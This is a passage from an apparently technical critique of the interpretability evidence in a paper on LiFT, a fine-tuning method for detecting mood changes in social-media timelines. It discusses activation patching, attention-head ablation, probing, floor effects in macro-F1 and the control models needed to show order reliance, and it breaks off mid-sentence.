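*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a small transformer trained on a number theory problem. Its attention weights correctly indicated that the inputs at prime-numbered positions were important, but they were misleading about which of those inputs mattered most. Position 31 had the largest effect under activation patching but received less than 1% of the attention, while position 11, one of the two that received the most attention, was not among the ten most influential. By analogy, LiFT's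 shift might show that the history matters without showing which posts do.

### Removing heads

A stronger test removes specific attention heads and checks whether an order-dependent behaviour disappears. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) did this in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* for serial recall, the task of repeating a list in its original order. They focused on induction heads, which respond to a repeated token by attending to the token that followed it the first time. This helps the model continue the earlier sequence.

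To find these heads, they gave each model a sequence of 1,000 tokens twice in a row. A head's induction score is its average attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. They then tested recall with lists of 14 letters, after showing the model several lists with correct copies. The table gives the probability that the model, after recalling one letter, next recalled the letter that followed it in the list.

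| Model | No heads removed | 50 induction heads | 50 random heads | 100 induction heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | .98 | .28 | .90 | .12 | .21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | .97 | .00 | 1.00 | .25 | .00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1.00 | .64 | .80 | .10 | .50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | .97 | .00 | .60 | .08 | .17 |

Removing 50 induction heads damaged ordered recall far more than removing 50 random heads in both instruction-tuned models, which is good evidence that induction heads support ordered recall. Removing 100 random heads also destroyed recall in both models, so the damage from removing 100 induction heads is not evidence of a specific role for them. In the base Llama model, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads.

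In a second experiment, Bajaj and colleagues gave the models 500 words in random order, repeated one from the middle, and measured the probability the models assigned to the word that had followed it. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, that probability was .0042 with one induction head removed and .0002 with 100 removed. When 100 random heads were removed instead, it was .0059. The Llama models showed little preference for the following word to begin with, so removing induction heads could hardly reduce it.

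Their random heads came from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores, so they may not have come from the same layers as the induction heads. An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025), did take both sets from the same layers. Removing the induction heads, about 5% of the total, eliminated the models' preference for neighbouring items, while removing the same number of other heads had a much smaller effect.

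According to *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), researchers who ablate attention heads should check that the code removes the intended head, use a continuous measure that is not already near its limit, and compare the result with matched heads on data not used to choose the heads. In the study's example, five selected heads passed the comparison with random and layer-matched heads, but the evidence that they were specific to the task was not robust.

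For LiFT, a researcher would first have to show that shuffling the history changes the fine-tuned model's answers, because labelling a mood may not require order the way repeating a list does. The researcher could then use half of the test users to find the heads whose attention to earlier posts grew most during fine-tuning. On the other half, the researcher would measure order reliance with and without those heads, using the log-probability of the correct label because macro-F1 is so close to its floor. If removing the selected heads eliminated order reliance, but removing the same number of other heads from the same layers did not, the selected heads would be part of how the model uses order.

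## What replacing history activations shows

The last of the four LiFT analyses, activation patching, is the only one that intervenes in the model's run.

### The procedure and the result

Ali and colleagues took a sample of 150 TalkLife test posts, stratified to control the mix of examples, and did the following with OLMo-7B before and after LiFT:

1. Shuffle the earlier posts and leave the rest of the prompt as it was.
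2. Run the model on the shuffled prompt and store the hidden states of the history's tokens at one layer.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, overwrite the history's hidden states at that layer with the stored ones, and let the remaining layers continue from there.
4. Compare the answers with those from the clean run.

They repeated this at selected layers and defined four measures: the fall in macro-F1, the change in the predicted label's logit, the change in the margin between the two highest label logits, and the share of posts whose label changes. Logits are the scores a model gives to possible answers before converting them to probabilities.

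The paper bases its conclusion on macro-F1, which patching lowered substantially more in the fine-tuned model than in the starting model. The difference was largest in the early-to-middle layers, peaking around layers 6 and 12. Ali and colleagues take this to confirm that "temporally structured history representations are causally necessary for prediction" under LiFT.

They plot the harm but do not give its size or margin of error in the text, and with only 150 posts the margin could be wide. If the sample has the same mix of labels as the full dataset, it contains about 7 switches and 16 escalations. If the model finds three of the seven switches and wrongly labels four other posts as switches, its F1 on that class is .43. If patching then makes it miss one more switch, the F1 falls to .31 and the macro-F1 falls by about .04. A peak at one layer could therefore come from a few posts.

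### What follows from the architecture

Because of the attention mask, the history's tokens can attend only to each other and to the instruction and demonstrations before them, which are the same in both prompts. So once the shuffled states are patched in at some layer, the history's hidden states match those of the shuffled run in every later layer too. The tokens after the history attend to the true history up to the patched layer and to the shuffled history from there on.

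If the patch comes before the first layer, no information from the true history reaches those tokens, so the model gives exactly the answer it would give to the shuffled text. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a closely related result for two prompts of equal length that differ only at certain positions. Replacing the keys and values at those positions in every layer with those from the other prompt makes the model reproduce the other prompt's output. The proof goes layer by layer and doesn't depend on what the model has learned. If the activations at all the other positions match the other run when they enter a layer, those positions receive the same information from attention, so their activations still match when they leave it.

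Replacing the history's activations after the last layer does not change the answer, because no later layer uses them. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) proves more generally that changing the prompt's hidden states at one layer can affect only later layers.

Let $D_\ell$ be the harm from a patch after layer $\ell$, with $\ell = 0$ for a patch before the first layer. For a model with 32 layers and a shuffle $\pi$,

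$$D_0 = S(H) - S(\pi H) \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_{32} = 0$$

So $D_0$ is the order reliance for that shuffle. If shuffling the text does harm, the effect has to disappear somewhere between the first layer and the last.

In experiments on single words, replacing hidden states changed a model's answer only up to a certain layer. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) tested several models by asking for the capital of Italy and replacing the hidden states of "Italy" with those of "France" from another prompt. Each model answered "Paris" when the replacement was at an earlier layer and "Rome" when it was at a later one. *MicroLens* (2026) reports a similar test with Russia and Japan. The replacement produced "Tokyo" up to layer 21 but left the answer as "Moscow" from layer 22, because the hidden states of later tokens already contained information about the country.

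Patching should therefore do the most harm in the early-to-middle layers of any model that reads the history, with or without LiFT training. After a patch at layer 6, the model still has 26 layers in which to read the shuffled posts, so the patch may show little more than shuffling the text would.

Patching shows at which layers later tokens draw on the history. If replacing the history activations at layer 12 makes the answer worse, later tokens still take information from the history after that layer. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model uses the history in some way, since the replaced activations can affect the answer only through those later tokens.

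However, the two models may read the history at different layers, which complicates the comparison between them. Suppose the starting model reads the history only in layers 1 to 5, and the fine-tuned model only in layers 13 to 20. Patches at layers 6 and 12 would then harm only the fine-tuned model, even if shuffling the text harmed both equally. Comparing $D_0$ for the two models would avoid this problem, but the paper does not report it.

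### Harm without order reliance

A patch in the middle layers can also harm a model that does not use order. For example, a model might find the gloomiest earlier post, wherever it is, and compare Friday's post with it. In the early layers, Friday's tokens encode the position of the gloomiest post. In later layers, they use that position to retrieve the post's details. The shuffle swaps Monday's gloomy post with Wednesday's cheerful one.

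| Where the patch occurs | Place noted in the early layers | What the model finds there later | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | first | Monday's gloomy post | unchanged |
| Before the first layer | second | Monday's gloomy post | unchanged |
| Between the two steps | first | Wednesday's cheerful post | can change |
| After the last layer | first | Monday's gloomy post | unchanged |

Shuffling the text never changes this model's answer, so its order reliance is zero. But patching activations between the two steps leads it to the wrong post. The harm from patching is zero at both ends and peaks in the middle.

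It would therefore help to know whether the harm at layers 6 and 12 exceeds $D_0$. A model that depends on order could also show such an excess, but its reliance on order would not be enough to explain it, since shuffling the whole text did less damage. A likely cause would be a conflict between the information later tokens received before the patch and the information they receive after it.

Differences in length between posts make such conflicts more likely. Suppose Monday's post has 10 tokens and Wednesday's has 14. In the original prompt, Wednesday's post begins at the eleventh position of the history. Swapping the two posts keeps the total length the same but leaves few words in their original positions. Wednesday's post now takes up the first 14 positions, so the eleventh holds a word from the middle of that post. If the activations at Friday's tokens already encode where the latest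 post begins, those tokens will attend to the middle of a sentence instead.

Experiments on single words avoid this problem by matching lengths. *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, for example, paired countries whose names have the same number of tokens. Ali and colleagues preserved the history span, which keeps the current post in place but does not align the posts within the history.

### Hidden states that no text produces

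In the middle layers, the patched run combines the history's hidden states from the shuffled prompt with the current post's hidden states from the original prompt. The current post's states may already contain information about the true order. Each set of states occurs naturally on its own, but in general no single prompt would produce both.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a geometric example to show that combining parts of natural hidden states can produce an unnatural one. If all of a network's natural states lie within a circle of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, since they are on its edge. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural states in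 practice when they tested three common ways of altering hidden states, although none of these replaced the states of a whole stretch of text.

Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore what is unusual about it, but it can activate parts of the network that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues built a small network that distinguishes two classes, A and B, and added the average difference between the classes to states from class B. The network then classified these states as A, as intended. But in one of the two cases, the answer came entirely from a unit that is inactive for every natural input, so the apparent success revealed nothing about how the network normally recognizes class A.

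Makelov and colleagues described a related problem in 2023 with subspace patching, which replaces only a hidden state's component along a chosen direction. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for another, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0 for natural inputs, but changing it would change the model's answer. Patching along the direction (1, 1) from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), which changes the answer even though neither number affected the model's answers to natural inputs.

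Wu and colleagues replied that it was unclear how often this happens in practice. LiFT's patch avoids this problem anyway because it replaces whole vectors, so copying (1, 0) would leave the second number at 0.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers can detect such false successes. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts but could become active when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen identified which interventions had produced the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

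On a pronoun task, two common measures of how far hidden states are from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying these interventions, with AUROCs of .21 to .46. Checking how unusual LiFT's patched states look would therefore not settle whether the result is reliable.

Liu and Chen also looked for false successes in unmodified models, and their results partly support Wu and colleagues. In Pythia-6.9B, they ran subspace patching that had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The patching still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of such successes on subject–verb agreement depended on neurons outside that range.

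Liu and Chen found no successes that depended on neurons outside their normal range when they replaced a token's whole hidden state, as LiFT does for every token of the history. This is somewhat reassuring, but their test can miss false successes. It caught 80% to 94% of them when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unusual. LiFT's patch could create such unusual combinations because it mixes two sets of natural states. Liu and Chen also patched one token at a time, which disturbs a model much less than replacing a history of several hundred tokens.

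Their standard of success was also stricter, because an intervention counted only if the model gave the answer that belonged to the other prompt. In the LiFT experiment, any loss of macro-F1 counts as harm, and many kinds of disturbance can lower that score.

### The choice of corruption and measure

How researchers corrupt a prompt can change what patching appears to show. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two methods on factual questions. One adds random noise to the vectors of the key words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". They then restored clean activations in the corrupted run to see which layers mattered. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

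Zhang and Nanda found a possible reason in another task, completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads help by copying the right name. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name .58 of their attention on average. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads worked the same way with the names' roles reversed. When they used noise instead, the heads gave .26 of their attention to one name and .21 to the other. The noise had removed the information and also disrupted the mechanism.

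Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words with similar ones where possible. By this standard, shuffling real posts is better than adding noise, although a shuffled timeline is less natural than a sentence about a different landmark. Zhang and Nanda tested only inserting clean states into a corrupted run, and leave the opposite direction, which LiFT uses, to future work.

They also recommend measuring the difference between the logits of two answers instead of a probability. In the sentence task, the right name had an average probability of only .03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. For this reason, measuring probability failed to detect one attention head that normally makes the right answer less likely. Macro-F1 has the same limitation near its minimum, and the starting OLMo-7B scores near that minimum on TalkLife.

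Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer the logit difference to measures that depend only on the final answer, which can exaggerate a small change if it crosses a threshold. But the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that damages the model in general may bring all the logits closer together and change the difference without affecting anything specific to the task. They recommend looking at the individual answers' scores as well.

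Another weakness of the margin that Ali and colleagues define is that it compares the two highest logits regardless of which label is correct. Suppose the logits for "no change", "switch" and "escalation" are 3, 1 and 0, and a patch turns them into 1, 3 and 0. The model now gives a different answer, but the margin is still 2. A better measure would be the logit of the correct label minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. If "no change" is correct, this measure falls from 2 to −2.

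### Necessity and sufficiency

Heimersheim and Nanda use "noising" to mean inserting corrupted states into a clean run, and "denoising" to mean inserting clean states into a corrupted run. Noising need not involve random noise. It tests whether the clean states are necessary to maintain a behaviour, while denoising tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. A positive result on one test does not imply one on the other.

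They illustrate this with two components, A and B, that feed into a third. If the third needs both, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one in a fully corrupted run does not bring it back. If either one is enough, corrupting only one leaves the behaviour intact, and restoring one in a fully corrupted run brings it back.

The same logic applies to a model that reads the history both before and after the patched layer. The table shows what would happen if the model used these two readings differently.

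| How the model uses its readings of the history | Shuffled states put into the clean run | Clean states put into the shuffled run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the early reading matters | no harm | no recovery |
| Only the late reading matters | harm | recovery |
| Both must show the true order | harm | no recovery |
| Either one is enough | no harm | recovery |
| The two must match, in any order | harm | harm |

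The model that looks for the gloomiest post belongs in the last row. It scores as well on the shuffled text as on the original, so inserting clean states into the shuffled run can only lower its score. Ali and colleagues report only the kind of experiment in the middle column, where three of the five models show harm. The opposite experiment would distinguish among those three.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, uses a convenient scale for such restorations:

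$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $M$ is the chosen measure. The value is 0 if the patch restores nothing and 1 if it restores everything. If shuffling the text hardly changes $M$, however, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is unreliable. For a model in the last row, the raw difference in scores would be more useful.

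LiFT's result also depends on how the history is corrupted. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* states that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Shuffling the history changes the order of events, but it also changes which post comes last and breaks up runs of related posts. The experiment therefore shows only that the fine-tuned model needs some part of what differs between the original and shuffled histories.

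The original states can also be necessary to different degrees. If patching lowered macro-F1 from .32 to .28, the original states would contribute to the score, but the model would achieve most of it without them.

Noising can also underestimate how much a model normally uses a component, because other components may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that become active only when researchers disable the heads that usually do the job. They report that in a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect.

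Compensation could distort a comparison between two models. Suppose the history normally raises the correct label's logit by 2 in both models, and a patch removes this contribution. If the starting model compensates for 70% of the loss and the fine-tuned model compensates for none, the logit falls by 0.6 in the starting model and by 2 in the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model would then seem to rely on the history more than three times as much, although both models use it equally without the patch.

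The shuffle could also disturb the two models by different amounts. Liu and Chen cite work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, which found that patching results include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and inserted states. LiFT adds signals about place and time to every token. If these signals make the hidden states of true and shuffled histories differ more than in the starting model, the same shuffle disturbs the fine-tuned model more.

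### Controls

Before interpreting the harm from a shuffle, a researcher could compare it with the harm from other patches at the same layer, in both models.

| States inserted over the history | What the patch tests |
|---|---|
| The history's own states from the clean run | Whether the code works (nothing should change) |
| A history with only the older posts shuffled | Order, with the latest earlier post kept in place |
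| Another user's history, in true order | Content, without any disorder |
| The original states plus random noise | Sensitivity to any disturbance of the same size |

Shuffling only the older posts largely separates the use of order from the use of the most recent earlier post, as it does when the model reads the shuffled text directly. It also helps in patching experiments because the combined length of the older posts does not change, so the most recent earlier post stays at the same positions. If the test prompts included the true labels of earlier posts, as LiFT's template suggests, this control would also keep the previous label in place. A full shuffle usually puts another post's label there, which could cause errors in a model that simply repeats the most recent label.

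The researcher could also swap two older posts with the same number of tokens. Every other post would then keep its position, and only the two swapped posts would conflict with what the later tokens had already attended to. A timeline of twenty short posts will often contain such a pair.

Patching in activations from another user's history requires a donor history with the same number of tokens. The researcher can get one by choosing among many users and trimming the oldest post. If this patch does much more harm than a patch from the user's own shuffled history, the model depends mainly on what the user wrote. If both do equal harm, the history's value might lie entirely in its order, or the harm might come from the mismatch that both patches create.

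To match the noise to the shuffle, the researcher measures how far the shuffle moves each token's hidden state and adds a random vector of that length. Zhang and Nanda's results suggest that random noise may disrupt the model in ways that real text does not. A useful alternative is to add the changes that shuffling causes in the hidden states of other users' histories. These changes have realistic directions but contain nothing about the order of this user's posts. If adding them does as much harm as patching in this user's own shuffled states, the patching result is not specific evidence that the model relies on order.

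In a stronger test, the researcher would predict which answer the patched model will give. They could write timelines in which swapping two older posts changes the correct label, say from "no change" to "switch", and have annotators confirm both labels. The model should also answer "switch" when it reads the swapped text directly. If patching in activations from the swapped history then moves the model towards "switch" in particular, general damage becomes a less likely explanation.

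Patching could also show which part of the reading process causes the harm. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* points out that the informative experiments are those its proof does not cover, such as replacing values without keys in a limited band of layers. Keys help determine which positions later tokens attend to, and values determine what information is retrieved from those positions. In the model that searches for the gloomiest post, replacing only the values in the later layers would reproduce the harm, because the model would attend to the right position but retrieve the wrong post.

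## Measuring an increase: comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

A claim that fine-tuning *increases* order reliance needs measurements from two models, because shuffling the history might harm the starting model just as much as the fine-tuned one. Let $S_0$ be the starting model's score and $S_1$ the fine-tuned model's. The increase is then a difference of differences, order reliance after fine-tuning minus order reliance before:

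$$\Delta = \Big[S_1(H) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_1(\pi_k H)\Big] - \Big[S_0(H) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_0(\pi_k H)\Big]$$

If shuffling lowers the fine-tuned model's score from .50 to .44 and the starting model's from .40 to .38, then $\Delta$ is .06 − .02, or .04.

*Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) shows why a baseline is needed. It tested systems that use a language model to forecast quantities such as electricity use and traffic, along with simplified versions that remove or replace the language model. Shuffling the input harmed the forecasts about equally in both. If researchers had tested only the full systems, they might have attributed to the language model a sensitivity to order that the other parts already had.

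Ali and colleagues calculate a difference of this form for demonstrations. They compare how much adding demonstrations helps the LiFT models with how much it helps the starting models, using the same test posts for all four scores. The average difference was +.021 over all models and +.003 for OLMo-7B. The same calculation with true and shuffled histories would give $\Delta$.

### The starting model has little to lose

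On TalkLife, the starting OLMo-7B never scores above .064 macro-F1, so it can lose at most that much. After LiFT, it scores .298 to .324. With three demonstrations, a corruption that lowers the fine-tuned model's score by a fifth removes .065, more than the starting model's entire score. Without demonstrations, a drop of a tenth is enough to exceed the starting model's score. The fine-tuned model can therefore easily lose more, even if the starting model depends just as heavily on the history.

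Damage that has nothing to do with order can produce the same pattern. Suppose a patch disrupted both models so badly that they chose among the three labels uniformly at random. With TalkLife's class frequencies, both would score about .24 over the three classes, so the fine-tuned model would lose .06 to .08 and the starting model would gain .18 to .23.

These scores are for the full test set, and Ali and colleagues do not report scores for the 150 posts they used for patching. If that sample had equal numbers of each class, a model that always gave the same answer would score .167, and the two models' scores before patching might be much closer together.

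Some of the other models avoid the problem because they score about the same before and after LiFT, so both versions could lose about the same amount. Without demonstrations, OLMo-1B scores .225 on TalkLife before LiFT and .224 after it. With one demonstration, Qwen-32B scores .300 before and .320 after.

### Absolute and relative losses

When the two models start far apart, the answer can depend on whether the researcher subtracts or divides. Here is an invented example:

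| | True history | Corrupted history | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | .06 | .03 | .03 | 50% |
| After fine-tuning | .32 | .24 | .08 | 25% |

The absolute loss rises by .05, but the relative loss falls by half. The absolute loss is more useful to a support service that wants to know how much worse its labels would become. The relative loss measures what share of the model's performance depends on the history, but it is unstable when the model's score is near zero. For a model that scores .008, a drop of .004 is a 50% loss.

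If the range over which one model's score falls contains the other model's range, the first model's loss is larger on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. This would be the case if the fine-tuned model fell from .32 to .02 and the starting model fell from .06 to .03. In the table, the two ranges do not overlap, so either loss can be the larger one, depending on the scale.

### Doubling the logits

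Measures based on logits avoid the floor of macro-F1 but have a scale problem of their own. Suppose a model's logits for "no change", "switch" and "escalation" are 2, 1 and 0 with the true history, and 1.4, 1.2 and 0 with a shuffled one. Now double all the logits:

| | True history | Shuffled history | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2, 1, 0 | 1.4, 1.2, 0 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
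| All logits doubled | 4, 2, 0 | 2.8, 2.4, 0 | 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 |

Doubling a model's logits doesn't change how it ranks the labels, so the doubled model gives the same answer as the original to every post. But its change in margin is twice as large, so by that measure it relies twice as much on the order of the history. Fine-tuning often changes how confident a model is, and LiFT's focal loss also affects confidence. A larger change in margin after LiFT could therefore come from larger logits alone.

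This also affects the log-probability of the correct label, but less. If the correct label is "no change", its log-probability falls by 0.32 in the original model and by 0.41 in the doubled one. A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's logits by one number. The researcher chooses that number to make the correct labels as probable as possible on separate posts with true histories. If one model's logits are exactly twice another's, its divisor is also twice as large, so the difference disappears. The researcher then applies each model's divisor to the shuffled prompts too.

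The share of changed labels depends on how close the model was to giving a different answer, but not on the size of the logits. A model that always answers "switch" by a wide margin will change few labels, while one with narrow margins will change many after any disturbance.

The corrected log-probability is the best main measure for $\Delta$ because it has no floor at zero. A study can also report macro-F1, with both absolute and relative losses, and the share of changed labels. If these measures disagree about the direction of the change, any claim of an "increase" needs to specify the scale used.

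### Using only the posts that both models get right

Another way to avoid the floor effect is to keep only posts that both models label correctly when given the true history, so that both start at 100% accuracy. On TalkLife this might leave very few posts. If OLMo-7B mostly answers "switch" before LiFT and "no change" after it, both models will be correct on hardly any posts.

The restriction also removes the most interesting posts, those that the starting model gets wrong because it ignores the order of events and the fine-tuned model gets right because it uses that order. The current text alone may be enough to decide the remaining posts. Because every selected answer is correct, any change to an answer makes it wrong, so even a random disturbance will look like harm.

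Choosing a different set of posts for each model would be worse. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, studied how models use facts supplied in a prompt. In one experiment, the prompt contained either only the facts needed for an answer or those facts padded to a total of 25 or 50. Extra facts appeared to help, with scores of .591 for the needed facts alone, .737 for 25 facts and .649 for 50. But the three conditions covered 125, 77 and 105 questions, and the 77 were easier on average. On the 77 questions shared by all three conditions, the scores were .752, .737 and .730, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

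The restricted analysis can still serve as a check if both models are tested on the same posts. Selecting the posts with one set of demonstrations and measuring the losses with another helps keep answers that were correct by chance in the first run from automatically counting as losses in the second.

### Answer format

A fine-tuned model may also write its answers differently, which can distort a comparison. In another experiment, Canedo tested how much it reduces a model's performance to tell it to answer only from the supplied facts. The prompt with this restriction also required an answer line in a fixed form, while the freer prompt did not. The scoring program looked for the fixed form first and, if it found none, tried to extract an answer from the free text.

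This fallback recovered 76 answers, all from the freer prompt. On the same responses, the restriction appeared to lower the score by .045 with the fallback on and raise it by .039 with the fallback off. Both results were statistically significant, and Canedo concluded that the experiment could not measure the effect.

LiFT training teaches a model to write one of the permitted labels and stop. The starting model may add an explanation or use other words. If shuffling the history changes how often a program can extract a label from the starting model's replies, part of the measured reliance on order will reflect formatting. A researcher can avoid this by calculating the probability of each permitted label and taking the most probable one as the model's answer, which gives every model a valid answer to every post.

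In a test of history reliance, the prompts with and without a history should also contain the same instructions. Canedo first compared prompts with and without facts, but only the prompts with facts told the model to use only those facts. On questions that required four steps, supplying the facts seemed to lower the score by .338. When both prompts had the same instruction, the facts raised the score by .147, although 12 questions were too few to establish a benefit. Canedo retracted the earlier finding.

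### Which model to compare with

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the starting model includes every effect of fine-tuning in $\Delta$. Training on TalkLife teaches a model the answer format, how common each label is and how the users write. Any of these could change its response to a shuffled history. For example, a model that rarely gives a valid label has few correct answers that shuffling could make wrong. Teaching it the format increases the number of such answers.

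To isolate what the model learned from the order of events, a researcher needs controls that receive the same training with shuffled histories. Let $R_{\text{start}}$ be the order reliance of the starting model, and use subscripts for ordinary fine-tuning and LiFT on true or shuffled histories. Then

$$R_{\text{LiFT,true}} - R_{\text{start}} = (R_{\text{LiFT,true}} - R_{\text{LiFT,shuf}}) + (R_{\text{LiFT,shuf}} - R_{\text{ord,shuf}}) + (R_{\text{ord,shuf}} - R_{\text{start}})$$

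Suppose the four values are as follows.

| Model | Order reliance | Difference from the row above | What the difference reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | .01 | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, shuffled histories | .03 | .02 | Answer format, label frequencies, familiarity with the posts |
| LiFT, shuffled histories | .04 | .01 | LiFT's added embeddings, losses and curriculum |
| LiFT, true histories | .06 | .02 | Training on the true order |

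The total increase is .05, but only .02 of it comes from training on the true order.

In their shopping study, Kim and colleagues shuffled each training sequence only once, before training began. Reshuffling on every pass would show the model more varied examples, which could help it for reasons unrelated to order. LiFT needs a further precaution because each post in a timeline produces its own training example. A researcher could give every post a random number and sort all the histories from that timeline by those numbers, which keeps the order consistent across examples. The timelines in the demonstrations also need shuffling, or the control model would still see ordered examples.

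A model trained on shuffled histories has already seen shuffled input, so shuffled test prompts may disrupt it less than they disrupt a model trained on true histories. That alone could make the LiFT model seem more reliant on order. The comparison should therefore also test both models on true histories, as the shopping study did. If the model trained on the true order does no better there, training on that order has not helped it.

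In a second version of that test, the systems wrote the title of the next purchase instead of ranking candidates. Shuffled training lowered the score of SASRec, the small sequence network, by 8% to 11%, but raised that of LLaRA, one of the Llama systems, by 12% on CDs. Kim and colleagues suggest that a shuffle can create helpful patterns by accident, which is a reason to train the control on several different shuffles.

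LiFT already has matched models for comparison, because the ordinary and reduced versions had the same number of training steps and the same learning rates as full LiFT. Running the internal analyses on the ordinary version as well as the starting model would require no new training. However, the ordinary version of OLMo-7B also scores below .08 on TalkLife, so macro-F1 would still be close to its floor.

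The identity of the starting model is also worth checking, because the paper lists both the instruction-tuned OLMo 7B and the base model, and instruction tuning might itself change how a model responds to order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gives both kinds of OLMo model the same shuffled chains of reasoning to test whether their tolerance of disorder comes from pretraining or from later training. In its main experiments, the order of the lines hardly affected whether models could extract the answer.

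### Why probe scores and activations change anyway

Internal measurements need the same controls, because fine-tuning changes hidden states for many reasons, including the amount of training. In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) fine-tuned BERT on several tasks, then trained probes for other properties, including whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. The table gives this last probe's accuracy at the last layer after BERT was fine-tuned to recognize equivalent questions.

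| Question pairs used for fine-tuning | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| 2,500 | 81.4% |
| 7,000 | 77.5% |
| 364,000 | 54.1% |

Information about word order became much harder to decode after more training on the same task. When Mehrafarin and colleagues kept the number of updates equal, the accuracies at that layer differed by less than 2 points. The number of updates therefore mattered more than the variety of examples. The changes were small in the second of BERT's 12 layers and largest near the end. LiFT's probe scores rose mainly in the early-to-middle layers, so this effect doesn't obviously explain them.

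Ordinary fine-tuning also tends to make the trained labels easier to decode. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, counted how many clusters the examples formed when each cluster could contain only one label. In the smallest BERT model, sorting questions into 50 types took 399 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 after it. Probe accuracy rose from 68% to 84%. This task involved no history, so a label can become easier to decode just because the model was trained on it.

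Zhou and Srikumar also found that the arrangement of the labels became less similar between training and test data. Probes on posts from the fine-tuning set could therefore give a misleading picture of how the model represents new users' posts.

Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's activations on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned models with their starting models on the first five tokens of random web text. They translated the average differences into words and also generated text with those differences added to the models' activations. A language-model agent given these results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could instead send the models up to 50 prompts succeeded in 39%.

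Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting to training data on a single subject. Adding one unrelated text for every ten in the fine-tuning set weakened the traces considerably, and broad chat tuning left little or no trace. LiFT's last stage trains only on mood timelines, so its activations may well carry such a trace.

A constant trace would not affect LiFT's probes, however, because rescaling the hidden states removes anything that all the examples share. The trace would be a bigger problem in an experiment that put the starting model's history activations into the fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues found that one small Gemma model's activations had changed so much that inserting the starting model's activations did harm along almost any direction. LiFT's patching avoids this because both sets of activations come from the same model.

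Behaviour and hidden states can also change at different speeds. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules, but their hidden states still represented a missing rule and a remaining rule as equivalent when the two had the same meaning. The hidden states deteriorated only after many times more training. Similarly, a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its representations of French deteriorated only later. In larger models that write code, Luo and colleagues saw this pattern only in limited cases.

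They trace the slow change to random variation in the training updates. Halving the learning rate doubled the time the output took to change but roughly quadrupled the time the hidden states took. Their fine-tuning only narrowed what the models wrote, whereas LiFT teaches a new task, so the timescales may not carry over. Still, fine-tuning might change how LiFT uses a history without visibly changing the history's hidden states, or the reverse. The ordinary version of LiFT had the same number of steps and the same learning rates, so it is also a suitable control for random drift.

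### How uncertain the difference is

Ali and colleagues trained each model only once, so how much $\Delta$ varies between training runs is unknown. If $\Delta$ had a standard deviation of .03 across runs, a single run could easily be wrong by that much, while the average of five would have a standard error of about .013. Testing more posts doesn't reduce this error.

The patching sample is a second source of uncertainty. If patching changed the labels of 20% of 150 independent posts, the 95% confidence interval would be about 14% to 26%. The difference between two models could be even less certain, depending on how often patching changes both models' answers on the same posts.

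Posts by one user are not independent either. TalkLife's test set has about 3,740 posts but only 100 timelines, each from a different user. If there are $n$ posts with $m$ per user, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for posts by the same user, the equivalent number of independent posts is roughly

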